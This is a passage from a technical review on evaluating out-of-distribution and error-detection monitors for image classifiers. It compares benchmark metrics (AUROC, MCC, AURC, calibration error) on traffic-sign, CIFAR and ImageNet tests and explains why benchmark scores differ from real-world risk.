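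Rejecting everything can be sensible when a wrong answer does much more harm than a needless alarm. Suppose a wrong answer does ten units of harm and a needless alarm does one. Rejecting all 1,000 brightened pictures causes 552 needless alarms, or 552 units of harm. The invented monitor misses 98 errors and raises 150 needless alarms, for a total of 1,130 units. On unaltered pictures, where the same classifier is wrong only 6.3% of the time, rejecting everything would do 937 units of harm per 1,000 pictures and accepting everything would do 630. Deciding whether to reject a whole condition therefore requires measuring how often the classifier fails in it.

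The always-reject rule also requires a boundary between ordinary and corrupted pictures, and no natural one exists. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier still gets 80% of pictures right. Guérin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that new images almost always lie outside the region spanned by the training images, so strictly speaking only the training images are clearly in-distribution. Anthony and colleagues accept that there is no fixed boundary and define OOD separately for each experiment. This works for a study of ink marks, but two laboratories that set the boundary at different fog strengths will give the same monitor different scores.

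### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for the never-reject rule because classifiers are supposed to work beyond their training data, and a monitor that rejects every unusual picture of a dog defeats that purpose. In one of their examples, a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source should keep working on X-rays from other hospitals, but its monitor should raise an alarm for a CT scan or a picture of a hand.

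In a full-spectrum test, shifted pictures of known classes join the ordinary test pictures as familiar ones, and the monitor has to separate both from novel classes. For a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, Yang, Zhou and Liu added house numbers from SVHN and digits from USPS, another collection. These are AUROC values in percent for the softmax monitor and for Energy, a monitor that combines the raw scores of all labels:

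| Novel pictures | Softmax, standard | Softmax, full-spectrum | Energy, standard | Energy, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (notMNIST) | 88.8 | 32.5 | 99.7 | 25.5 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 99.4 | 39.7 | 99.9 | 37.6 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 98.7 | 52.2 | 99.9 | 51.0 |

An AUROC of 25.5% means Energy scored the letter as more familiar than the digit in about three out of four pairs. The scores would have fallen less with fewer house numbers, which made up most of the shifted pictures. Shifted pictures were 78% of the familiar ones.

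They also tried a score that measures only style. It uses the means and standard deviations of the values in the network's first layer, which reflect things like contrast and texture but hardly which object is present. In the standard test, it reached an AUROC of at least 99.8% on all three novel sets above. A monitor could therefore score almost perfectly on the standard digit test without recognising any digits.

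Their own monitor, SEM, tries to remove the influence of style. It estimates how common a picture's high-level features *x* are among the training pictures, and subtracts the same estimate for its style features $x_n$:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two logarithms are −10 and −4 for an ordinary digit, −25 and −19 for a house number, and −18 and −4 for a letter drawn in MNIST's style. SEM subtracts the second from the first, which gives −6 for both the digit and the house number, and −14 for the letter. A monitor using only the style score would reject the house number and accept the letter.

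The subtraction is exact only if style and content are independent, and in real features they rarely are. In the full-spectrum test, SEM reached 96.7% on letters but only 69.3% on CIFAR-10's objects. In the standard test, it scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10, below the softmax monitor's 98.7%, because it discards style differences that would have helped.

### Full-spectrum scores on ImageNet

In OpenOOD v1.5's full-spectrum test for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues add three shifted sets to 45,000 ordinary validation pictures: a random 10,000 from ImageNet-C, all 30,000 from ImageNet-R and all 10,000 from ImageNetV2. The novel pictures are the same as in the standard test. AUROC on the near sets fell by more than 10 points for most monitors.

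The scores also show how monitors did on the shifted pictures alone. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the full-spectrum value is a weighted average of the values for ordinary and shifted pictures. For the softmax monitor, with *A* for its AUROC on shifted pictures,

$$60.8 = \frac{45{,}000 \times 76.0 + 50{,}000 \times A}{95{,}000}$$

which gives *A* = 47%. The last column below comes from this calculation, assuming that every picture has equal weight. SHE compares a picture's activations with stored patterns for the known classes, and MOS uses a classifier trained with classes sorted into broader groups.

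| Monitor | Standard | Full-spectrum | Shifted pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 50 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |

The softmax monitor and SHE were no better than chance at telling a novel object from a shifted picture of a known one. MOS's score fell the least of all the monitors tested. Training the classifier with AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum score from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result on the near sets, so methods for making classifiers robust can also help monitors.

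Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a monitor should not flag shifted pictures. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and a system that withholds its answer after an alarm loses the benefit of a classifier that copes with blur. The second reason applies only when the classifier's answer is right, and in their test it often isn't. ResNet-50's accuracy on familiar pictures falls from 76.2% in the standard test to 54.4% in the full-spectrum one, which by the same weighted average means about 35% on the shifted pictures. A monitor with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept all of the shifted pictures, including the roughly 65% that the classifier gets wrong.

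Full-spectrum detection is therefore a good way to test whether a monitor confuses style with class, but it reveals little about whether the monitor's alarms protect a user from mistakes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports full-spectrum results on ImageNet and a 200-class subset, where versions of ASH, a monitor that prunes activations, score best. *COOkeD* (2025) also treats shifted pictures as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier "should be able to classify them". This is a reasonable goal for the classifier, but the monitor has to work with a classifier that may not meet it.

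### Rejecting only the errors

Guérin and colleagues start from the classifier's actual answers. Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's answer and Ω(*x*) for the correct label. The model's scope is the set of pictures that it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Out-of-model-scope detection is the task of rejecting every input the classifier gets wrong. It requires a correct label for each picture but no boundary between clean and corrupted pictures, so a dog too washed out to recognise is still a problem. The correct alarms change whenever developers retrain the classifier, but updating them only takes another run over the labelled test pictures.

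Guérin and colleagues tested whether OOD detection is a good substitute for this task, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as known sets. They paired each with nine other sets: three of novel classes, three with corruptions (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks. They tested each of the 27 resulting datasets with two networks, giving 54 cases.

A simulated perfect OOD detector used the datasets' own labels to reject every picture from the added set and accept every ordinary test picture. In the median novel-class case, it caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were all on ordinary test pictures. On corruptions and attacks, it missed a larger share, and many of its alarms were for pictures the classifier got right.

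The published accuracies for brightened CIFAR-10 pictures show how this happens. The classifier gets 630 of 10,000 ordinary pictures wrong, and 4,480 of the same pictures wrong at a brightness factor of 3. A monitor with a perfect OOD score rejects all the brightened pictures and none of the ordinary ones. At a factor of 3, it catches 88% of the classifier's errors, but 55% of its alarms are needless. At a factor of 2, it catches 76% of the errors, and 80% of its alarms are needless. A perfect OOD score is therefore a worse guide to how well a monitor flags errors when the shift is mild.

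Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors across the 54 cases and found that the rankings depended on the task. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of activations that training pictures produce, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead at detecting OOD pictures. Most of the monitors need a threshold, and they set each threshold to the value that best balanced detection and precision. A user without labelled examples of failures could not choose thresholds this well, so the ranking may differ in practice.

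The same reversal appears on ImageNet-OOD, whose novel pictures come from the same source as the known ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that Max-Logit slightly beat the softmax monitor at detecting novel classes, but lost to it by 2.8 points of AUROC when the monitors also had to reject misclassified ImageNet pictures. Max-Logit's advantage came from rating misclassified ImageNet pictures as more familiar, not from spotting novel objects better. This raises its score for detecting novel classes but lets more errors through.

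The errors-only rule also changes how developers should build a monitor. They usually fit it to all the training pictures, as examples of what is safe, although the classifier gets some of those wrong. One of the networks tested misclassified 127 of the 50,000 training pictures. Misclassified pictures tend to produce unusual activations, and a single one can widen the range that Outside-the-Box records. When Guérin and colleagues left such pictures out, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but leaving the pictures out takes almost no extra work.

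### The share of errors depends on the mix

The finding that a perfect OOD detector misses over 7% of errors depends heavily on how many novel pictures the test contains. If the classifier makes *E* errors on familiar pictures and the test adds *N* novel ones, the detector catches all *N* and none of the *E*:

$$\text{share of errors caught} = \frac{N}{N + E}$$

The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends on how many novel pictures researchers add to the test, even if the classifier and detector stay the same. If a classifier makes 600 errors on 10,000 familiar pictures, and every novel picture counts as another error, a perfect OOD detector flags all the novel pictures but none of those 600 errors. It therefore catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors (94%) when researchers add 10,000 novel pictures, 1,000 of 1,600 (62.5%) when they add 1,000, and 100 of 700 (14%) when they add 100.

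The classifier's accuracy matters in the same way. The CIFAR-100 classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested is about 77% accurate, so it makes roughly 2,300 errors on 10,000 pictures. If 10,000 novel pictures are added and each counts as an error, a detector that flags exactly the novel pictures would catch only 81% of the classifier's errors.

Novel objects are probably much rarer on most roads than in these tests, where they often make up half of the pictures or more. If so, the 7% understates the problem that Guérin and colleagues describe. Any measure that pools errors on familiar and novel pictures has this weakness, including the errors-only scores of real monitors. A report can avoid it by giving the share of errors caught for each kind of picture separately. Users can then combine the two figures in the proportion that applies to them.

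### Why OOD detection remains a separate task

An alarm for a probable error doesn't show what went wrong. If a car's monitor rejects an Austrian sign that the classifier was never taught, the maker needs to add a class and collect pictures of it. But if it rejects a familiar sign because the lens is dirty, the lens needs cleaning. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky defend novel-class detection for collecting new training data or building classifiers that keep learning new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that the risks and remedies differ even between shifts of the same general type. For example, removing noise may fix a noisy picture but would do little for other kinds of damage.

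The two tasks also seem to need different methods. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at finding a classifier's mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's confidence is the wrong thing to measure when looking for novel objects. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them. If an aeroplane has one of those features, the network may confidently call it a cat. This argument is more about how to build monitors than how to score them, because all three rules count the aeroplane as a missed alarm.

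One design keeps two scores and judges them together. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each picture one score for whether it is in-distribution and another for whether the classifier's answer is right. The system accepts an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. To rate the result, they use

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all familiar pictures}}$$

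and combine the two into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 familiar pictures, of which the classifier gets 900 right, and 500 novel ones. The system accepts 800 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 60 novel pictures. Precision is 800/900 or 89%, recall is 800/1,000 or 80%, and F1 is 84%. Even a perfect monitor could reach a recall of only 90% here, so the measure rates the classifier and monitor as a pair.

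A combined measure can rank two networks when their separate scores conflict. Li, Sha and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one with standard training and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD but worse at giving its own mistakes low confidence. The standard network did better on the combined measure. This result depends on the mix of test pictures, because a test with more digits would give more weight to detecting them.

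Their experiments on OpenOOD found that a second score helped clearly when the novel pictures were far from the known classes, but only slightly when they were near. Part of any gain is automatic, because they report the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds, and a system with two thresholds can always match a system with one by setting the second to accept everything. The small gain on near sets is therefore weak evidence that a second score would help with a foreign traffic sign that closely resembles a familiar one.

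## How monitors have performed on these benchmarks

In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues scored three monitors on whether they rejected altered and novel pictures and, separately, on whether they cancelled wrong answers. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Larger studies have found monitors that do much better than chance, but the best monitor depends on the kind of shift.

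### Three monitors on traffic signs and CIFAR-10

Ferreira and colleagues used LeNet, an old and very small network design with about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They trained it once on German traffic signs and once on CIFAR-10, and built 79 test sets around five threats: novel classes, adversarial perturbations, noise, shifts such as snow, fog and rotation, and "anomalies", meaning camera failures so severe that the picture no longer shows anything. They chose one monitor for each place where a monitor can get its data:

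- ALOOC reads the input and redraws it, with a separate network for each class. Its threshold is the average difference between the original and redrawn pictures of that class in training.
- Outside-the-Box checks the activations against their range in training. It first reduces the values in a hidden layer to two numbers, so that each picture becomes a point on a plane, and draws boxes around the training points of each class.
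- ODIN reads the output. It nudges each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top score, which affects familiar pictures more than unfamiliar ones. It also divides the raw scores by a constant *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With the temperature *T* set to 1,000, ODIN's scores for the 43 traffic-sign classes are all close to 1/43, or 0.0233. The alarm threshold was 0.0237, the lowest maximum score ODIN gave any training image.

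All three thresholds were set using only familiar pictures. The original ODIN also used unfamiliar pictures for calibration. Ferreira and colleagues considered this unrealistic because nobody knows in advance what a car will encounter.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation between alarms and the pictures that deserve them) to 1 (always right). Write TP for correct alarms, FP for false alarms, FN for missed pictures and TN for correctly accepted ones:

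$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 familiar signs and 200 foreign ones, and rejects 180 of the foreign signs and 610 of the familiar ones. The numerator is 180 × 390 − 610 × 20 = 58,000 and the denominator is about 254,500, so the MCC is 0.23. Rejecting signs by coin toss would, on average, reject 100 foreign signs and 500 familiar ones, which gives an MCC of 0.

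These invented counts closely match the real result for Outside-the-Box on Belgian signs. The monitor distinguished Belgian signs from familiar ones to some extent, stopping 90% of the former and 61% of the latter, but no driver would tolerate so many false alarms on familiar signs.

These are the MCC values that Ferreira and colleagues printed for novel classes, severe snow and fog, and an adversarial attack:

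| Classifier trained on | Pictures to reject | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | Snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs | Fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
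| German signs | Attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

The Belgian test has the contamination problem described earlier. Belgium and Germany share many signs, such as the stop sign, and Ferreira and colleagues don't mention removing them. Some of the missed alarms were probably for signs the classifier knew.

### Rows that don't add up

Some of the other figures for snow, fog and rotation can't be right as printed. On rotated CIFAR-10 pictures, ALOOC is listed with no false alarms, a detection rate of 71% and an MCC of 0. The first two figures should give a clearly positive MCC. If the test contained only one kind of picture, however, the MCC formula would divide zero by zero, which software usually reports as 0.

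The detection rates are also odd. On traffic signs, ALOOC's detection rate is 71% for both snow and fog, while its false-alarm rate rises from 0% in the snow test to 93% in the fog test. The unaltered signs are presumably the same in both tests, so the false-alarm rate should stay the same and the detection rate should vary. The table probably counts unaltered pictures as positive, and accepting one as a detection. The printed precision supports this, because it fits a test in which a fifth of the pictures are positive, and the unaltered pictures were the smaller group.

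Swapping both the labels and the decisions doesn't change the MCC, so the MCC values for snow and fog can still be used. It is better not to use the detection and false-alarm rates from the same rows.

ODIN's results on novel classes have a similar problem. Its threshold was the lowest value among tens of thousands of training pictures, so nearly every familiar picture should pass, but the printed false-alarm rate on traffic signs is 99%.

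### Whether the monitors were random

With 10,000 test pictures, a monitor that rejected pictures at random would almost always have an MCC within 0.02 of zero. Values of 0.81, 0.47 and −0.28 are far outside that range. The negative value means that ALOOC rejected clear signs more often than foggy ones. Fog lowers contrast, which may make a picture easier to redraw. This could explain why the monitor's score varied with fog, but in the wrong direction.

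Ferreira and colleagues ran a statistical test across all the data sets to compare the monitors with each other. ODIN came first most often, but the differences were too small to declare a winner. This result does not mean that the monitors were no better than chance.

Many of the values are near zero all the same, and the thresholds may explain a good part of that. Suppose a monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and unfamiliar pictures, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 90%, and one picture in six is unfamiliar. Three thresholds, each set with familiar pictures alone, give these results:

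| Threshold | Familiar pictures rejected | Unfamiliar pictures caught | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average familiar score | 50% | 96% | 0.35 |
| 95% of familiar pictures pass | 5% | 57% | 0.56 |
| Most extreme of 39,200 training pictures | Almost none | 1% | 0.10 |

ALOOC used the first type of threshold and ODIN used the third. Outside-the-Box is also close to the third type, because its boxes span the lowest to the highest training value and the tests also included enlarged boxes. Adding training pictures can only widen the original boxes, which makes the monitor more permissive.

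Ferreira and colleagues say that tuning on familiar data alone drastically lowered the monitors' performance. The lack of unfamiliar examples is only part of the reason, because the second threshold in the table doesn't need them either. Reporting AUROC alongside the MCC would have shown how much of the failure came from the scores and how much from the thresholds.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

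A monitor also has to leave good answers alone. On unaltered pictures, Ferreira and colleagues compared the classifier by itself with each combination of classifier and monitor, again using MCC:

| System | German signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With ALOOC | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With Outside-the-Box | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The paper doesn't explain how cancelled answers count in this score. If they count as wrong, the monitors discarded very roughly half of the correct answers on traffic signs, a large loss for a classifier that made few mistakes to begin with.

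Monitoring also took far longer than classifying:

| Monitor | Classifying one picture | Monitoring it | Memory for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 7.0 ms | 221.7 ms | 98.9 MB |
| Outside-the-Box | 2.1 ms | 52.9 ms | 6.4 MB |
| ODIN | 0.7 ms | 24.6 ms | 1.5 MB |

A camera running at 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds for each picture, so only ODIN would have kept up on the test computer. ALOOC needs so much memory because it stores a network for each of the 43 signs. The monitors took up about 96% of the total time mainly because LeNet is small, and their share would be lower with a larger, slower classifier. Zhang and colleagues timed monitors on a ResNet-50 and found that the softmax monitor and a few others added almost no running time, while some elaborate ones multiplied it by ten or more.

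### Better classifiers, better monitors

An MCC of 0.74 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 77% accuracy, which was far below the state of the art in 2021. Weak classifiers make monitoring harder. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, trained four larger networks on CIFAR-10 and saved a copy of each every ten passes through the training data. They ran three monitors, which they call supervisors, on these copies. Detection improved almost in proportion to the quality of the network.

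The monitors were softmax, ODIN and OpenMax. OpenMax uses distances between a picture's activations and those of the training classes to estimate the probability of an extra "unknown" class. These are AUROC values in percent for the first two, using the best copy of each network:

| Network | House numbers, ODIN | House numbers, softmax | Random noise, ODIN | Random noise, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
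| DenseNet-121 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
| VGG16 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 5.5 | 33.0 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |

On CIFAR-10, both monitors performed well above chance in most cases. On a third set, photographs from Tiny ImageNet, ODIN beat softmax on all four networks by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

The noise results are a reason not to rely on any one combination of monitor and network. ODIN was nearly perfect on Wide ResNet-28, but on VGG16 it rated the noise as more familiar than real photographs in about 94% of pairs. Henriksson and colleagues tuned each monitor once instead of separately for every network, which may have contributed. However, the softmax monitor, which needs no tuning, also failed on VGG16.

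They also measured what share of the pictures a system can accept while matching its accuracy on the original test set. Half of the pictures in each test were outliers, so a good monitor should accept about half. The system could accept 52% with ODIN on DenseNet-121 when the outliers were house numbers, but only 8% with ODIN on VGG16 when they were noise, so in the second case it would have to reject most of the ordinary photographs too.

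### Confidence as corruption gets worse

Softmax monitors work only if a classifier's confidence falls when its accuracy does. In 2019, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 types of corruption at five severities. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts *N* answers into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

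$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 blurred pictures. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it gets 80% right. On the other 400, its average confidence is 60% and it gets 50% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points.

These are the measured values in points, for the median of the 80 corrupted versions and for the version at the 75th percentile, which was worse than three quarters of them:

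| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides by *T* as ODIN does, but chooses *T* so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar pictures. The match is good on familiar pictures and under mild corruption, but much worse under strong corruption. Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each of many runs and averages the answers. An ensemble averages the answers of networks trained from different random starting points.

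Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew more severe, but the ensembles degraded least. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, but it still needs five times the computation of a single network for each image.

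Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, proposed building supervisors from uncertainty estimates of this kind. When a supervisor raises an alarm, a procedure brings the system to a safe state. The calibration results matter for this design mainly because it depends on a threshold. If a developer chooses a cut-off of 90% confidence because accepted answers are then usually right, the same cut-off can let through many more mistakes under severe blur. This can happen even if right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

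### Softmax against the specialised monitors

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared monitors from four research fields, which had rarely been tested against each other. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted ones, new varieties of known classes, and novel classes, and used the errors-only approach from the previous section.

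The measure here is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of answers that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For example, five answers ordered from most to least confident might be right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting the first one, two, three, four and five gives error rates of 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%, an average of about 20%. A perfect ordering would put both wrong answers last and lower the average to 13%. Only a classifier with fewer errors could lower it further, so AURC depends on both the classifier and the monitor.

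The Mahalanobis monitor was among the leading methods for novel classes at the time. These are its AURC values and those of the softmax monitor in percent, on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test pictures | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Novel classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
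| Novel classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

(The last three rows are high because of the mix of pictures. There are almost three house numbers for every CIFAR-100 picture, so even a perfect monitor would score about 42% in that row. In the two rows above it, a perfect monitor would score about 19%.)

The Mahalanobis monitor performed best on two of the three novel-class sets but was beaten on every other set. Jaeger and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Monitors designed for novel classes did best when the new pictures were very different from the known ones, but softmax monitors were the best or close to it on ordinary pictures, corruptions and new varieties. None of the specialised monitors beat softmax across the whole range. On novel classes alone, most monitors in the NINCO tests also failed to beat softmax consistently.

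However, "softmax" covers two monitors here, one that runs the network once and one that averages 50 runs with dropout. Which does better depends on the data. For a vision transformer classifying tissue slides, the dropout version was slightly better on slides like those in training but much worse on slides from another hospital, where its AURC was 30.4%, compared with 6.3% for the single run. Because a developer has to pick one of them beforehand, choosing softmax is riskier than the finding suggests.

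Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding problem that may have made softmax look worse in earlier comparisons. At the usual 32-bit precision, confidences extremely close to 1 become exactly 1, so the monitor can no longer rank those pictures. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the pictures. Switching to 64 bits without changing the network raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%, a larger gain than many of those claimed for new monitors.

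### No winner across data sets

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods on novel classes in OpenOOD v1.5 and found no overall winner. These are AUROC values in percent. KNN measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of the nearest training pictures:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
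| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH leads on ImageNet but is about 12 points behind softmax on CIFAR-10. ASH and ReAct also got much worse when the ResNet-50 classifier was replaced with transformers. Zhang and colleagues, who ran this comparison, suspect that most of these monitors suit the older kind of network they were designed for. The transformers classified ImageNet about five points more accurately, but their monitors were no better overall. So more accurate classifiers had clearly better monitoring among copies of the same network at different stages of training, but this link is weaker between different designs.

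They also made a first comparison with networks trained on much larger collections. CLIP, which can classify a picture by matching it with class names, was clearly better than an ImageNet-trained network of the same size on the far sets, but the results on the near sets were mixed. DINOv2, with a simple classifier trained on top, was better on both. CLIP may be capable of better results than these, because most of the monitors don't work with it.

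GRAM did best in the 2026 ICONIC-444 tests but had been among the worst monitors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so these tests didn't produce an all-round winner either.

### Keeping a promise about errors

A developer might set the threshold to limit mistakes, for example so that at most 15% of accepted answers are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with ConfidNet, a monitor that learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the correct class. They used an existing algorithm that looks for the threshold accepting the most pictures, subject to

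$$\mathbb{P}\{R > r^*\} < \delta$$

where *R* is the error rate among accepted answers, *r*\* is the limit of 15%, and δ is the chance of exceeding the limit that the developer will tolerate. A smaller δ gives a more cautious threshold.

On new pictures from the same source, the error rate stayed within the limit or very close to it. On corrupted pictures, the error rate exceeded the limit at one threshold after another as the severity rose, starting with the least cautiously set. The guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same source as those used to set the threshold, and corruption violates that assumption.

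For the car in fog, the developers could include simulated fog among the pictures they use to set the threshold. The monitor would then probably reject more signs on clear days, and the 15% limit would hold only for the types and amounts of fog in that mixture. If they left fog out, the limit would not be guaranteed on foggy days.

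## What separates a benchmark score from risk in use

Suppose the developers knew exactly how often their classifier misreads signs in simulated fog. They still couldn't say how much harm to expect from it. For that they would need something like

$$\text{expected harm per picture} = \sum_c P(c)\; e_c\; h_c$$

where *P*(*c*) is the share of pictures taken in condition *c*, $e_c$ is the share of those on which the car acts on a wrong answer, and $h_c$ is the average harm when it does. A benchmark helps to estimate $e_c$ for a few simulated conditions, and the other two quantities have to come from somewhere else. The formula also scores each picture separately, while a car's camera sends a continuous stream of them.

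### How common each condition is

mCE counts its 15 corruption types equally, however common each one is in use. Suppose classifier A gets 10% of foggy pictures and 40% of noisy ones wrong, while classifier B gets 30% and 15% wrong. Their error rates on corrupted pictures depend on the mix:

| Mix | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Half fog, half noise | 25% | 22.5% |
| 80% fog, 20% noise | 16% | 27% |

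B makes fewer mistakes with equal weights, but A makes fewer once fog makes up more than about 56% of the corrupted pictures. Mistakes on clear pictures also count. If 90% of all pictures are clear, and A gets 6% of those wrong and B gets 4% wrong, B makes fewer mistakes overall even with the second mix (6.3% against 7.0%).

In the 2019 results, ResNet-18 had a better mCE than VGG-19, but VGG-19 had a lower corruption error in fog (75% against 78%). ResNet-50 beat both on all 15 corruption types, so it is the better choice for any mix of those types, at least if the five severities are equally common. They probably aren't, since thin mist is more common than thick fog in most places.

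Hendrycks and Dietterich write in their abstract that ImageNet-C shows "which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". That holds when one classifier has the lowest error on every corruption. Otherwise, the better choice depends on where the classifier will be used, and a single average isn't enough to determine it. Researchers can also publish the error for each corruption and severity, so that a developer with weather records can use them to reweight the average.

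### How rare the failures are

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the pictures it should reject and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. If *π* is the share of pictures it should reject, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

For a million pictures, the results are:

| | Half are bad | One in 1,000 is bad |
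|---|---|---|
| Bad pictures | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 450,000 | 900 |
| False alarms | 25,000 | 49,950 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 1.8% |

The monitor's AUROC is the same in both columns, but in the second, more than 98% of alarms are false. A car's camera running at 25 frames a second takes 90,000 pictures an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about 4,500 false alarms an hour. Because neighbouring frames look alike, many of these would merge into fewer, longer alarms, but the driver would probably still learn to ignore them.

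Benchmarks often contain a far higher share of bad images than a camera would capture on any road. The corruption tests by Ferreira and colleagues combine each full altered version of a data set with a fifth of the unaltered one, so altered images outnumber unaltered ones by roughly five to one. With that mix, 99% of the hypothetical monitor's alarms would be correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct when one picture in 1,000 is bad. Even measuring a rate that low is hard, because it would produce only nine false alarms, give or take three, on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would give 45, but at least 655 of them show novel objects, so some of the 45 alarms might well be correct.

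The share of pictures the classifier gets wrong also changes from hour to hour. If it gets 30% of signs wrong in thick fog and the monitor's two rates stay the same, 89% of the monitor's alarms there are correct. A car could therefore give an alarm more weight when its weather data indicate fog than on a clear day, though the tests on corrupted pictures showed that the rates seldom stay the same.

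### Conditions that last

Ferreira and colleagues fed images to their monitors one at a time in random order, because the available data sets come in that form. On a road, foggy frames usually come one after another, which can make a system do better or worse than its benchmark score.

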